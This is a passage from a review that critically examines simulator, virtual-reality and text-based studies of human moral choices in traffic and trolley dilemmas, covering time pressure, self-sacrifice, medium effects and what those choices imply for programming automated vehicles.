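The researchers used trials with an empty lane to count mistakes, since participants had no reason to hit the only obstacle on the road. Participants hit it in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to respond and in 12.0% when they had one. The range of the estimated values also halved with the shorter time. Sütfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people's moral preferences were less clear under pressure or people pressed the wrong key more often. Participants with one second showed no tendency to stay in their lane, so the mistakes were not just failures to react in time.

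Later experiments have found conflicting effects of time pressure on people's choices. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In one of the driving experiments it covers, time pressure made participants less likely to minimize harm, and in another it made them more likely to sacrifice themselves.

### Numbers, age, sidewalks and self-sacrifice

*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) and *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) both describe the other Osnabrück experiment. Both papers report testing 216 people and excluding 27, which left 62 women and 127 men with an average age of 24.32. Faulhaber and colleagues also thank Bergmann and Schlicht as members of the same study project. Although Pucci and Gagliardi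 list them in separate rows, the papers clearly share one dataset, so their agreement does not count as a replication.

The set-up resembled the earlier one, with a headset, arrow keys, four seconds to decide and no brakes. The car traveled at 36 km/h. When one man stood in one lane and two, four or six in the other, participants hit the single man in 95.4% of trials. The size of the larger group made no significant difference.

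Participants also tended to spare the younger person. About 90% spared a child over an adult or an elderly man, and 72% spared the adult over the elderly man. To test whether participants were just avoiding the taller figure, Faulhaber and colleagues added a kneeling man as tall as the child. Participants still spared the child 79% of the time, so height probably doesn't explain most of the effect. But 62% also spared the kneeling man over a standing one. Bergmann and colleagues attributed this to the likelihood of injury, because a car would hit a kneeling man's head. Some of the preference for children may have the same cause.

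In another set of trials, the car drove along a one-lane street toward a group of men, and the participant could save them by driving onto the sidewalk and hitting one man there. With two men in the street, 85% did so, and with three or more about 92% did. Participants also tended to hit an adult on the sidewalk to save a child in the street. The researchers had expected people to protect pedestrians on the sidewalk much more, since traffic law entitles them to feel safe there.

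In the self-sacrifice trials, participants drove on a mountain road with two to seven men in one lane and a chasm in the other. They drove into the chasm 52% of the time to save two people, 63% to save four and roughly 70% to save five or more. Bergmann and colleagues classed 39% of participants as altruists, who always sacrificed themselves, and 20% as egoists, who never did. Another 17% switched to self-sacrifice once the group was large enough, and the rest followed no consistent pattern.

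Those figures are weak evidence of what people would do with their lives at stake. Driving into a virtual chasm is harmless, and Bergmann and colleagues point out that participants had no real survival response. Some told the researchers that they had steered into the group to stop the car because they thought it was moving slowly enough to injure people but not kill them. An "egoist" may therefore have been weighing other people's injuries against their own death. Results also vary widely between experiments. In Pucci and Gagliardi's review, the self-sacrifice rate was 82.2% in one experiment with 40 participants and zero in another with 15.

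Faulhaber and colleagues describe the participants' behavior as consistently utilitarian. The description fits choices between different numbers of people, although Bergmann and colleagues note that many duty-based theories also imply that a driver should hit one person instead of several. It fits choices based on age less well, because one person is harmed whichever way the car goes. Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that people may be counting years of healthy life instead of lives. That is possible, but if a choice can be called utilitarian on either measure, it is hard to find a choice that would be evidence against the theory.

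The design may also have encouraged participants to count people. They saw one group after another that differed only in size, which Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge could have suggested that the task called for arithmetic. Some participants dropped out because they were uncomfortable hitting virtual people, and the final sample excludes their choices.

### When injury is only possible

The Osnabrück trials never told participants how likely a collision was to hurt someone. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, stated the chances of injury in four online experiments with 94, 276, 111 and 200 participants. Participants did not drive but programmed an automated vehicle in advance for a dilemma in a tunnel. Five pedestrians step out, and the vehicle can either continue toward them or swerve into the wall and endanger its owner.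 Participants then watched a simulation of the vehicle following their instruction.

In the first experiment, the owner and the pedestrians faced the same chance of serious injury, between 10% and 90%. If each pedestrian faces that chance, swerving always cuts the expected number of injuries to a fifth, because it endangers one person instead of five. Someone who only counted expected injuries would swerve at every level of risk. Participants became slightly less willing to swerve as the chance rose, probably because they gave their own safety extra weight.

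The second experiment varied the risks to the pedestrians and the owner separately. Participants were more willing to swerve when the pedestrians were in greater danger and less willing when the owner was. In the third, they could set a threshold for the pedestrians' risk above which the vehicle would swerve. The average threshold rose with the owner's risk but always stayed below it, so on average people accepted a larger risk to themselves to spare five others a smaller one. That average describes few individuals well because the researchers scored "always swerve" as 0 and "never swerve" as 100, so one participant of each type would average 50 though neither set a threshold.

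De Melo and colleagues call swerving the utilitarian choice throughout, but admit in a footnote that this can be wrong when the pedestrians' risk is low. If swerving gives the owner a 90% chance of injury and continuing gives each of the five pedestrians a 10% chance, the expected number of injuries is 0.9 for swerving and 0.5 for continuing. An engineer who trained a vehicle on choices labeled this way could teach it to swerve even when continuing would do less harm.

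In the fourth experiment, participants swerved more often after being told that most earlier participants had swerved. When developers survey the public about such choices, the answers may partly reflect what people believe others think.

### Two seconds in a full-sized car

In the Osnabrück experiments, participants expected a choice in every trial and could change lanes by pressing a key. *Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues, 2020) made the task more like driving. Its 32 participants sat in a full-sized Ford sedan surrounded by screens and drove at 45 mph along a road with two lanes in each direction. Each participant faced only one emergency, in which five pedestrians appeared out of the fog on a crosswalk two seconds ahead of the car, too close for the driver to stop in time.

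For 16 of the drivers, a single pedestrian was approaching from the left, so steering left meant hitting one person instead of five. Only 43% of these drivers steered left. Samuel and colleagues compared this with 89% in an earlier virtual trolley experiment and concluded that two seconds is too short for people to make the decision they would make with more time.

The other 16 drivers faced the same five pedestrians with nobody on the left. Only ten (62.5%) avoided the group. The other six hit five people when they could have hit no one, which no moral theory recommends. Something other than moral judgment must explain most or all of those collisions, and it could equally explain many of the collisions in the first group. Seven drivers in the first group avoided the five pedestrians, and the difference of three drivers could easily be chance.

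The set-up may explain this. Samuel and colleagues had told participants to stay in the right lane, so steering left meant disobeying an instruction. The screens also went black five times shortly before the crosswalk, to imitate a driver glancing at something inside the car. Two seconds is also very little time to change lanes. Samuel and colleagues cite evidence that 85% of drivers can respond to a newly visible hazard within 1.4 seconds, but a driver who starts to steer after 1.4 seconds at 45 mph has only about 12 meters left.

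Samuel and colleagues suggest that stress made drivers fixate on the people in front of them and stop looking for alternatives. Their eye-tracking data give this limited support. In the group with one pedestrian on the left, drivers glanced right less often over time, but the decline began before anyone appeared on the crosswalk. Their glances to the left, where the alternative was, did not change significantly. The researchers did not record steering or braking, so they cannot distinguish a driver who never tried to turn from one who turned too late. Drivers who hit five people agreed about as strongly as the others that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible.

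### A choice or a reflex

In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers’ Ethical Choices?*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross had 16 people drive a simulator for at least ten uneventful minutes before a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus and into their lane. The drivers could hit the truck, swerve right into barriers or swerve left into the bus. Fourteen tried to brake, but the experiment had disabled the brakes, so most could not respond as they wanted. Afterward, the researchers asked the drivers what they thought had happened.

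At the wheel, 43.75% of the drivers avoided the school bus. When they later watched a video of the scene and picked the most ethical response, 68.75% chose one that would avoid it, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. None of the drivers described the event as an ethical choice, and the researchers are not sure that they had noticed the bus. If they had not, those who steered left were not deciding to sacrifice the children on board.

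In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025) tested whether reflexes could explain such results. They gave 31 undergraduates six versions of the truck-and-bus scene in a desktop simulator with no working brakes. The two vehicles were in view for four, five or seven seconds, but the rear one pulled out only two seconds before a collision. The rear vehicle was the truck in three versions and the bus in the other three. The researchers counted harming the bus as worse because it would carry more people.

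Participants made the less harmful choice 44% of the time with four seconds to view the scene, 74% with five and 61% with seven. The layout made a larger difference, with rates of about 80% when the truck pulled out and about 40% when the bus did. Participants swerved right roughly twice as often as left. When the truck pulled out, the researchers coded both swerving right and going straight as less harmful, so a driver who acted on reflex or froze would score well. When the bus pulled out, the less harmful choice was to turn left into the truck. The simplest explanation is that many participants steered away from the oncoming traffic without comparing the passengers in the two vehicles.

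Wang and colleagues conclude that more time to take in the scene leads to more utilitarian choices, at least when the truck pulls out. But every participant saw the scenes in the same order. The share of less harmful choices rose from the first truck scene to the last, but fell from the first bus scene to the last. Participants may have just become more practiced at swerving right.

A high rate of choosing the smaller group does not prove that people are acting morally. In *Ethics or Self-Preservation?*, Kaul and Yamani asked online participants to watch a simulated automated vehicle and intervene if they thought it should change lanes. When five bollards stood ahead, about 96% intervened, whether the other lane was empty or held one bollard. That is almost the same as the 95.4% who hit one man instead of several in Osnabrück, even though people have no moral duty to bollards. People may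 have moral reasons to avoid a group of pedestrians, but a driver who only wants a less damaging crash would steer the same way.

Researchers can separate these explanations in a simulator by including the right comparisons. Leaving one lane empty shows how often people fail to carry out a maneuver they have every reason to make. Swapping the obstacles between lanes shows whether drivers habitually steer to one side, and asking drivers what they saw can reveal whether they knew they had a choice. The four-second Osnabrück trials hold up fairly well on these comparisons, since participants rarely hit an obstacle when the other lane was empty and researchers varied the lanes in most scenes. The two-second results are much weaker evidence of moral preferences, but they are useful for showing how badly people perform in emergencies.

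### From what drivers do to what vehicles should do

Sütfeld and colleagues argued that moral judgments depend heavily on context, so a model for automated vehicles should be based on human decisions made in the same context. They called value-of-life models "a viable solution for real world applications in self-driving cars", though they said their own was not ready for use. Faulhaber and colleagues also offered their results as guidance, but warned that copying human behavior to please customers might be a fallacy.

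In a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Keeling (2017) objected that the paper's argument either derives an "ought" from an "is" or assumes that people's snap decisions determine what is right. That assumption needs a defense, because the engineers who program a vehicle are not deciding in an emergency. Keeling would start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism (roughly, the view that right conduct follows principles people could agree on).

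Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response* that they had not proposed copying human behavior without reflection. They said developers could change the fitted values or remove a factor to comply with the law or a moral theory. They also argued that the four-second choices were too consistent for critical thinking to have broken down, and that philosophers disagree about which theory is best. Observed choices could supply starting values and show where a theory conflicts with public intuition.

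This is a reasonable use of the data, but limiting the data to this role concedes Keeling's main point, because the experiment cannot justify the higher-level rules. The reply also criticizes utilitarianism because it could direct the car toward whoever is best protected, which would penalize cyclists for wearing helmets. Yet participants in Osnabrück tended to spare the kneeling man over the standing one. If they did so because he was more vulnerable, a model fitted to their choices could also steer the car toward the helmeted cyclist.

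The results from Samuel and colleagues make the argument from context harder to accept. Two seconds at the wheel is closer to a real emergency than four seconds with arrow keys. If a vehicle should do what people do in the same context, it should hit the five pedestrians more often than not. Samuel and colleagues conclude the opposite, that software might make the choice people would have preferred with more time. That seems right, but it makes considered judgment the standard, rather than behavior at the wheel. A written question may then work nearly as well as a headset, especially since *How does the method change what we measure?*, a later comparison of the two in traffic dilemmas, found only minor differences.

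Bergmann and colleagues are more cautious. They say that their data cannot yield moral conclusions without a moral theory, and propose the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust principles and judgments until they fit each other. They found that their results agree with the rules of Germany's ethics commission on the number of people harmed, since the commission allows that programming vehicles to minimize injuries could be justified. The results conflict with the commission's rules against choosing by age, expecting passengers to sacrifice themselves, and harming people who did not create the danger, such as a pedestrian on the sidewalk.

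A conflict of this kind is a reason to reexamine both sides. The commission has the stronger case on self-sacrifice, because a person's choice to die in a simulation does not give a manufacturer permission to sacrifice a real passenger. The sidewalk result is also a weak reason to change the rule. Participants could not tell why the men were standing in the street, and they might have protected the man on the sidewalk more often if the others had carelessly stepped in front of the car.

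## The same scenario in writing and in virtual form

Survey answers are hard to compare with choices in a virtual car because the studies usually differ in participants, scenarios and questions as well as medium. Several research groups have therefore presented the same scenario in two or more forms. Even then, something besides the medium nearly always changes, because turning a written scenario into a moving scene means adding details that the text left out.

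### Trolleys in text and on screen

The early comparisons used trolleys and trains. In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) gave the same people four sacrificial dilemmas both as text and as animated scenes, in two sessions an average of 102 days apart. In one dilemma, a train was heading for two or five people and the participant could divert it toward one. Participants watched the virtual version on an ordinary 30-inch monitor and responded with a joystick.

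In the text session, participants read at their own pace and then had 12 seconds to say whether the act was "appropriate". In the virtual session, they had 10 seconds to act and then watched the result for 8 more, including the bleeding bodies on the track. On average, they took the utilitarian option in 76% of the text dilemmas and 95% of the virtual ones. These figures exclude six of the 40 participants, whose skin conductance readings were missing or extreme.

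The gap came mainly from people who had read the dilemmas first. Of these 19 participants, 11 were more utilitarian in the virtual session and none were less so. Of the 15 who began with the virtual session, four were more utilitarian in that session and one was less so. Patil and colleagues suggest that people like to be consistent, so those who had already acted in a vivid scene gave written answers to match, while answering a dry written dilemma had less influence on what people did later. With groups this small, the difference between the two orders was only marginally significant. In addition, 17 of the 18 participants whose scores stayed the same had taken the utilitarian option every time in both sessions, so they could not have scored any higher.

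*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Twenty people read the dilemma, and another 20 wore a headset and stood on a virtual bridge. Among the readers, 20% called pushing morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it, while 70% of those on the virtual bridge pushed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, 63.3% of those on the virtual bridge pushed, while 10% of the readers called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it.

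### Approving and acting

Both experiments changed the task as well as the medium, because readers judged an act and participants in the virtual scene carried it out. Patil and colleagues cite a text-only experiment in which people were more likely to say they would do something than to call it acceptable, so part of the 19-point gap in their own study could have arisen without any virtual scene. This explanation works less well for the footbridge, where readers were no more likely to say they would push than to approve of pushing. Still, a reader who says "I would do it" is admitting that they are willing to kill someone, whereas a participant with a joystick knows that nobody will be hurt.

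The virtual footbridge also encouraged pushing in ways that the text did not. Before the dilemma, participants with the headset had to push a virtual object in a control task. During the dilemma, a voice told them that they could save the people by pushing the man, and added, "If you're going to push him, do it now". Francis and colleagues checked whether the joystick itself prompted people to push: 40 people answered written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard. The device made no difference, but the check did not cover the control task or the voice.

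Other researchers have since found gaps in the same direction. In one footbridge experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 43% of participants made the utilitarian choice in virtual reality and 30.8% in text. In a trolley experiment, the figures were 82% and 76.7%. Across the review, the gap ranges from about 5 percentage points to more than 60. Virtual scenes seem to make people more willing to sacrifice someone in these dilemmas, but the gap varies too much for a single correction to convert written answers into virtual ones.

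### Emotional arousal

An earlier experiment had found no such gap. In *Virtual morality*, Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues (2012) placed people in an immersive version of the trolley problem. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, 90.5% of participants took the utilitarian option when it meant pulling a lever, and 88.5% when it meant leaving the lever alone. These rates were similar to those in published surveys, but the surveys had questioned different people, so the experiment could not show whether anyone acted against their own judgment.

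The two teams also seem to disagree about emotion. In the experiment by Navarrete and colleagues, participants who were more aroused were less likely to choose the utilitarian option. That fits the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that people tend to reject sacrificing someone when they react quickly and emotionally, and to accept it when they reason more slowly. Patil and colleagues therefore expected the virtual scenes to be more arousing and to lead to fewer utilitarian choices. Skin conductance showed that the scenes were more arousing, but participants made more utilitarian choices. To explain this, the researchers drew on Fiery Cushman's theory that people attach emotion to outcomes as well as to acts. When people can see the potential victims, letting five of them die may feel worse than causing one death.

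The two results are compatible, although Pucci and Gagliardi describe them as opposites. Navarrete and colleagues related arousal to choice among people who were all in virtual reality, while Patil and colleagues compared virtual reality with text. Virtual reality could make people more aroused and more utilitarian overall, even if the calmest people in it were the most utilitarian. Patil and colleagues could not check this, because only 5% of the choices in their virtual scenes were non-utilitarian. Their recordings also included the eight seconds in which participants watched people die, so some of the arousal came after the choice. Francis and colleagues had the same timing problem. In their virtual footbridge dilemma, heart rates rose by five or six beats a minute but did not predict who pushed.

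Cushman's theory has found little support in later tests. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a footbridge experiment in which researchers made the consequences of doing nothing more or less conspicuous, and participants' choices hardly changed. But Patil and colleagues had found a gap on the first dilemma of each session, before participants had seen anyone die. Ten of 33 people declined the utilitarian option in text, and only three did so on screen. It is still unclear why virtual scenes have this effect.

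### Traffic dilemmas in six formats

*How does the method change what we measure?* (2019), by members of the Osnabrück group, came closer to changing only the medium. Participants always chose which of two obstacles in the road to spare. A text format named the obstacles on a gray background, while a naturalistic format showed the road from the driver's seat.

The first experiment had 85 participants, who each made 20 choices in each format. About half wore a headset and had roughly four seconds per choice, and the others used a desktop monitor without a time limit. In the second experiment, 93 people wore the headset throughout and responded in both formats at two speeds. At the faster speed, they had 1.2 seconds for the road scenes and 1.6 seconds for the text. The two experiments covered six combinations of format, equipment and speed.

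The choices were similar in all six. Participants spared children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and elderly people about 10%. But in the second experiment, they spared elderly people more often in the road scenes than in the text, perhaps because, as some participants reported, the virtual elderly figures were hard to tell from younger adults. Preferences based on age also weakened at the faster speed, and the researchers could not tell whether participants were making more mistakes or had too little time to weigh the options.

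The comparison between text and road scenes is stronger than the one between headset and monitor. Each participant saw both text and road scenes in one sitting, so differences between people do not affect the comparison, although participants may have tried to be consistent. The headset and monitor comparison used separate groups of 43 and 42 people, and only the headset group had a time limit. The researchers estimated the preference for the young at 9.5 in log-odds, where 0 means no preference. The estimated difference between headset and monitor was 1.0, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 4.4, so the equipment may have had no effect or may have changed the preference by almost half.

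There are at least two possible reasons why these choices changed less than those in the trolley experiments. One is that participants had the same task throughout, instead of judging an act in one medium and performing it in the other. The other, which the researchers suggest, is that classic dilemmas make people choose between obeying a rule against killing and saving more lives, while in their traffic dilemmas participants mostly had to decide which victim mattered more. Separating these explanations would require an experiment in which participants both judge and act in each medium, with both kinds of dilemma.

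### A snap decision and a considered one

The Italian study *Moral dilemmas in self-driving cars* (Lucifora, Grasso and colleagues, 2020) kept the medium the same but varied how long participants had to decide. It put 84 university students, 74 of them women, in a simulator with a headset, a steering wheel and pedals. When a child ran into the road, the students could hit the child, swerve right into three pedestrians on the sidewalk or swerve left into two road workers, and 92% hit the child. They then drove to a similar scene in a city, where the simulation paused and the experimenter explained the options. With unlimited time, 35% chose to hit the child and 61% chose to hit the workers.

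Lucifora and colleagues conclude that people follow mainly utilitarian principles in an emergency and other criteria when they have time to reflect. The conclusion about emergencies goes beyond the evidence. Hitting the child killed the fewest people, but it was also the result of braking and staying in the lane, which the researchers acknowledge was the least risky maneuver for the driver. Even among those who chose to hit the child after reflection, only 46% said it was because fewer people would die. The others blamed the child for crossing carelessly.

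The considered answers are also an imperfect measure. Every participant did the fast task first, and the experimenter then told them that they had "reacted instinctively" the first time, which could easily prompt a different answer. Of those who chose the workers, 75% explained that they took the child and the three pedestrians to be a family and wanted to protect it. The researchers had set up a choice between one, two and three lives, but many participants were deciding whether to break up a family. Readers of a written version can make such assumptions too, but the text could have said that the four were strangers.

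### Drawings and animations

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, asked what an automated vehicle should take into account. In one study, 103 people, mostly students, saw traffic scenes as line drawings. In another, 101 people saw them as 3D animations. The studies took place about a year apart. Both groups also read a description of each scene, then rated the relevance of ten considerations, such as physical harm and damage to the car, from 1 to 5.

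Most ratings differed little between drawings and animations, but some differences were statistically significant. In scenes with little danger, the average rating for preserving the car was 3.81 with drawings and 3.11 with animations. In dangerous scenes, the average rating for a pedestrian's own responsibility was 3.12 with drawings and 3.55 with animations. Gros and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as greater utilitarianism. That is doubtful, because a utilitarian who wants to reduce total harm has no direct reason to care who is to blame, and the animations also raised the ratings for social status.

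The animations may have made the scenes look more dangerous. The researchers asked participants whether each scene was "critical", meaning that harm was likely. With drawings, 60% correctly classed the low-danger scenes as non-critical, compared with 50% with animations. Someone who thinks a pedestrian is about to be hit has good reason to care less about damage to the car. If this explains the difference, the two groups were applying similar values to what they saw as different situations. The formats also differed in movement, color, depth and camera angle, and Gros and colleagues accept that they cannot say which of these mattered.

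### Ordinary driving, read and watched

Most of these experiments concern unavoidable crashes. In 2023, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević proposed using virtual scenes of ordinary driving, in which researchers would separately vary the three components of the ADC model: the driver's character, obedience to the rules and the outcome. Cecchini and colleagues published two experiments of this kind in September 2026.

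Study 1 had a final sample of 457 ethicists, drawn from nearly 4,000 invited scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. Of these ethicists, 231 read the scenarios and 226 watched them as computer-generated video clips on their own screens. The scenarios were lightly adapted from the school run and the trip to the animal hospital in the earlier study of philosophers, and participants again rated one version of each from 1 to 10. Readers and viewers answered the same question, so this experiment avoids the mix of approving an action and taking it that makes the trolley results hard to interpret.

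The table gives the difference that each component made to the average rating.

| Comparison | Text | Video | Both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character minus bad character | +1.06 | +3.72 | +2.39 |
| Rule obeyed minus rule broken | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.14 |
| No collision minus collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +1.05 |

Viewers responded much more strongly than readers to the driver's character. Readers' ratings depended on whether there was a collision, while viewers' ratings were almost the same either way. Viewers rated drivers who obeyed the rule higher than drivers who broke it (4.94 versus 3.28), but readers rated them lower (3.79 versus 5.17).

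The two groups were almost equal in size, so the combined effect of rule-keeping is about halfway between the separate ones, at (−1.37 + 1.66) / 2 ≈ 0.14. This is not statistically different from zero. A Bayesian comparison of how well the models fit the data favored the one without an overall effect by about 12.6 to 1, which is good evidence that the average is close to zero. Obedience changed the ratings by well over a point in each group, but in opposite directions, so the combined figure alone might wrongly suggest that ethicists do not care whether drivers obey traffic rules.

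### An unexplained reversal

Strangely, readers preferred drivers who broke the rule. In the earlier study, philosophers read nearly the same texts, and obeying the rule raised their ratings by 2.73 points. The effect therefore differed by 4.1 points between the two groups of readers, more than the 3.03 points between readers and viewers in Study 1. The medium cannot explain the larger difference, because both groups read the scenario.

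Cecchini and colleagues did not expect this result and say they have no compelling explanation for it. They suggest that readers may have seen passing a stop sign as a minor breach of convention, or imagined circumstances that excused it. But it is unclear why the earlier readers, who also had training in ethics, would not have done the same. The changes to the texts may have mattered, and an error in preparing the texts or the data could also produce a reversal. Cecchini and colleagues offer their raw data on request, so other researchers could check for such an error. For now, the viewers' result is the more credible of the two, because it is in the same direction as the results of the earlier written study and Study 2.

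### Cruel drivers and missing participants

The large effect of character in the videos may have more to do with these particular clips than with video in general. To show bad character, the clips opened with an abusive parent in one story and a man being violent toward a stray dog in the other. Watching a parent be abusive is much more intense than reading that a parent is abusive. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that such strong portrayals may have exaggerated the effect of character and led viewers to overlook the collisions. The collisions were also minor, so viewers might react differently to a serious crash. As in the earlier study of philosophers, all the drivers in both studies were human, and the signs of bad character had nothing to do with driving.

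The researchers excluded 339 of the 796 participants in Study 1 (43%). They removed 208 for leaving too much unanswered, 96 for giving nearly uniform answers and 35 because the survey software had flagged them as possible bots. The exclusion rates were similar in the two groups (41% of viewers and 44% of readers), so exclusions alone probably did not create the contrast between them. But the exclusions do make the sample less representative of ethicists, since someone who gives uniform answers may be careless or may sincerely see little difference between the items.

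Study 1 is a better test of whether moral theories matter than the earlier study, because it had 149 deontologists, 146 virtue ethicists and 142 consequentialists. Participants' moral theories again made no significant difference to how much each component counted. The questionnaire that sorted them into these groups is still a weak point, because the answers fitted its three-part structure poorly.

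### Students in a projection room

In Study 2, up to 25 students at a time watched the scenes in a room with a 360-degree screen and entered their ratings on tablets. The analysis covers 146 of the 206 students who took part. Each student rated 15 clips from five stories, two of them from Study 1. In the three new stories, a cow blocks the road as a man drives his pregnant wife to the hospital, a driver has to yield to an ambulance on a narrow mountain road, and a fire marshal deals with a riot.

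All three components raised the students' ratings of how acceptable the conduct was to them personally: good character by 3.27 points, obeying the rule by 0.88 and a good outcome by 0.73. The effects were similar when students rated how acceptable the conduct was for society.

Cecchini and colleagues write that the results match the ADC model more closely as the setting becomes more realistic. Study 2 cannot establish this because it had no text group. It also differed from Study 1 in its participants, its stories and the number of clips each person rated. Outcomes mattered more to the students than to the ethicists who watched videos, but the three new stories could explain that difference as easily as the larger screen.

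The study's design may explain why students classed as deontologists, who should care most about rules, gave slightly *higher* ratings to drivers who broke the rule. The researchers had left out the versions in which all three components were good or all three were bad. In the remaining versions, two-thirds of the drivers who broke the rule had good character, compared with one-third of those who obeyed it. A direct comparison of the two groups is therefore partly a comparison of good people with bad ones. The main analysis reduces this problem by estimating the three effects together.

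### Which answer to give the vehicle

Suppose a developer wants to know how strictly a vehicle should keep to minor traffic rules. One group objects after watching a driver break a rule, while another group reads about the same act and does not object. The difference shows that the presentation influenced at least one group, but not which group judged better. Averaging the two groups' answers would produce a vehicle indifferent to the rule, which matches neither group's view.

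One argument for relying on the viewers is that the public will see automated vehicles on the road, not read descriptions of them. Cecchini and colleagues make a similar point about how people judge real traffic. This is a good reason to use video to predict how bystanders will react, but a predictable reaction can still be mistaken. A viewer who is still upset about the dog may give a collision too little weight. A reader, who gets both the cruelty and the collision as text, may find it easier to consider both, but may also misjudge a danger that would be obvious on the road.

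A better approach is to find out which detail changed people's answers and ask whether it is a good reason to change them. How closely a car passes a cyclist is morally relevant, and video conveys it better than words do. A voice urging people to act quickly is irrelevant, as is a family that the participant has only imagined. Researchers could remove or correct such details and run the comparison again. They could also show people both versions, point out where their answers conflict and ask which answer they stand by. Patil and colleagues and the Osnabrück group collected answers from the same people in both forms, but did not ask them to resolve the differences.

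An answer can be the same in every medium and still be wrong. In Osnabrück, participants tended to spare women over men in all six formats. But no format let them choose to treat men and women equally, the option nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's survey preferred, so the results may agree because that option was missing.

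## How passengers, pedestrians and observers judge a simulated vehicle

Most people will encounter automated vehicles as passengers, pedestrians or onlookers, without controlling the steering. Several research groups have therefore asked what behavior people accept from a vehicle, rather than what they would do at the wheel.

### One swerve seen from several positions

Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, used virtual reality to show 184 people a car that could not avoid endangering someone. Each participant watched from the same position throughout, as a passenger, an onlooker, or a pedestrian in one of the two groups at risk. Some saw a car with a human driver, while others saw one with no steering wheel and a label on the front saying it was self-driving. In each of six trials, participants watched two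 clips, in which the car veered first toward one group and then toward the other. Both clips stopped just before impact. Participants then picked the action they found more acceptable and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

Passengers, pedestrians and observers mostly agreed. The researchers' statistical model estimated an 84% probability that a person would accept endangering pedestrians on the sidewalk to spare twice as many on the road. It estimated a 71% probability of accepting danger to a larger group of adults to spare a smaller group that included children. When the car could hit either two pedestrians or a parked van, 99% preferred the van, although this put the car's two occupants at risk. When the car had to either hit the pedestrians or drive off a cliff, only 53% preferred to endanger the occupants.

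Only in the cliff case did people's choices depend on whether they were passengers, pedestrians or observers. The odds of preferring the cliff were about 5.3 times as high for observers as for passengers, and about 3.6 times as high for pedestrians as for passengers. If 30% of passengers preferred the cliff, for example, odds 5.3 times as high would mean that about 69% of observers did. Two people were in the car and two were on the road, so the number of lives at risk gave no reason to prefer either outcome.

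Gros and colleagues showed people animations from outside the scene instead of putting them in it with virtual reality, partly because they considered an uninvolved observer impartial. They compare the observer's view to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing which position in society they will occupy. The comparison is imperfect because observers know they are safe, while someone behind the veil would have to allow for being the passenger at the cliff. Observers in Osnabrück were also not especially confident in their choices. In the scenario with children, their average confidence was about 36, whichever group they chose to endanger.

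Asking each participant to judge from every position would come closer to Rawls's idea. Kallioinen and colleagues avoided this because people remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. Trying to be consistent makes it harder to measure the effect of position, but it could help someone find a rule they accept from every position.

### Human drivers and machines

In virtual reality, participants' judgments did not differ significantly between human and computer drivers. This is weak evidence that people judge the two alike, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It had 184 participants across eight conditions, or about 23 in each, and the p-values for the three scenarios all fell between 0.07 and 0.10.

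In a second study, run online, Kallioinen and colleagues showed 368 people five-second animations of a car coming over a hill toward one to four pedestrians. The car could stay on course or swerve and endanger one person, either another pedestrian or its occupant. Participants readily accepted a swerve toward a single pedestrian when it spared several others, though less often if that pedestrian was on a sidewalk (76%) than on another road (88%).

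The type of driver mattered more when the occupant was at risk. With an automated car, people in every position were more willing to endanger the occupant when there were two pedestrians ahead than when there was one. With a human driver, the increase became statistically significant only at three pedestrians for participants in the occupant's seat, and at four for observers. Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that people more strongly prefer automated cars to minimize harm than human drivers.

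The conclusion is plausible, but these thresholds are not reliable enough to program into a vehicle. When participants in the occupant's seat judged a human driver, the comparison between one and two pedestrians had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A slightly larger sample might have moved the threshold from three pedestrians to two.

Participants showed self-interest mainly when the choice was between people inside the car and people outside it. Those who stood in the path of a human-driven car were the slowest to accept a swerve into another pedestrian, even though it would have spared them. They accepted it only when at least three people were in the car's path.

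### The same people as drivers and passengers

Benvegnù (2021), in *Moral Dilemmas in VR Driving Simulations*, had 15 people both drive and ride as passengers to compare the two experiences. Wearing headsets, they sat in a virtual car with failed brakes as it approached a fork. In half of the eight trials, they had four seconds to steer left or right, or they could do nothing and crash into an obstacle straight ahead. In the other half, the car decided. The choice was between hitting three people or one, or between hitting an elderly person or a child. In control trials, one of the two roads was empty.

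After each trial, participants rated how acceptable the action was, how responsible they felt, and their emotions. Acceptability ratings did not differ significantly between driving and being driven. Participants felt less responsible as passengers than as drivers, and they found a death less emotionally arousing and less unpleasant. When the car took an empty road and nobody was hurt, they found being driven slightly less pleasant than driving.

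The participants seemed to prefer driving in normal conditions and leaving the worst moments to the car. Benvegnù notes that level 3 cars do the reverse, driving themselves in normal conditions and handing control back in critical ones. The responses of 15 young adults at one university are weak evidence for such a preference. People may also find it less upsetting when a machine kills someone, yet not think that the machine should decide. The result for responsibility is based on only 11 people, because Benvegnù excluded those who scored high on a test of how much they wanted to look good.

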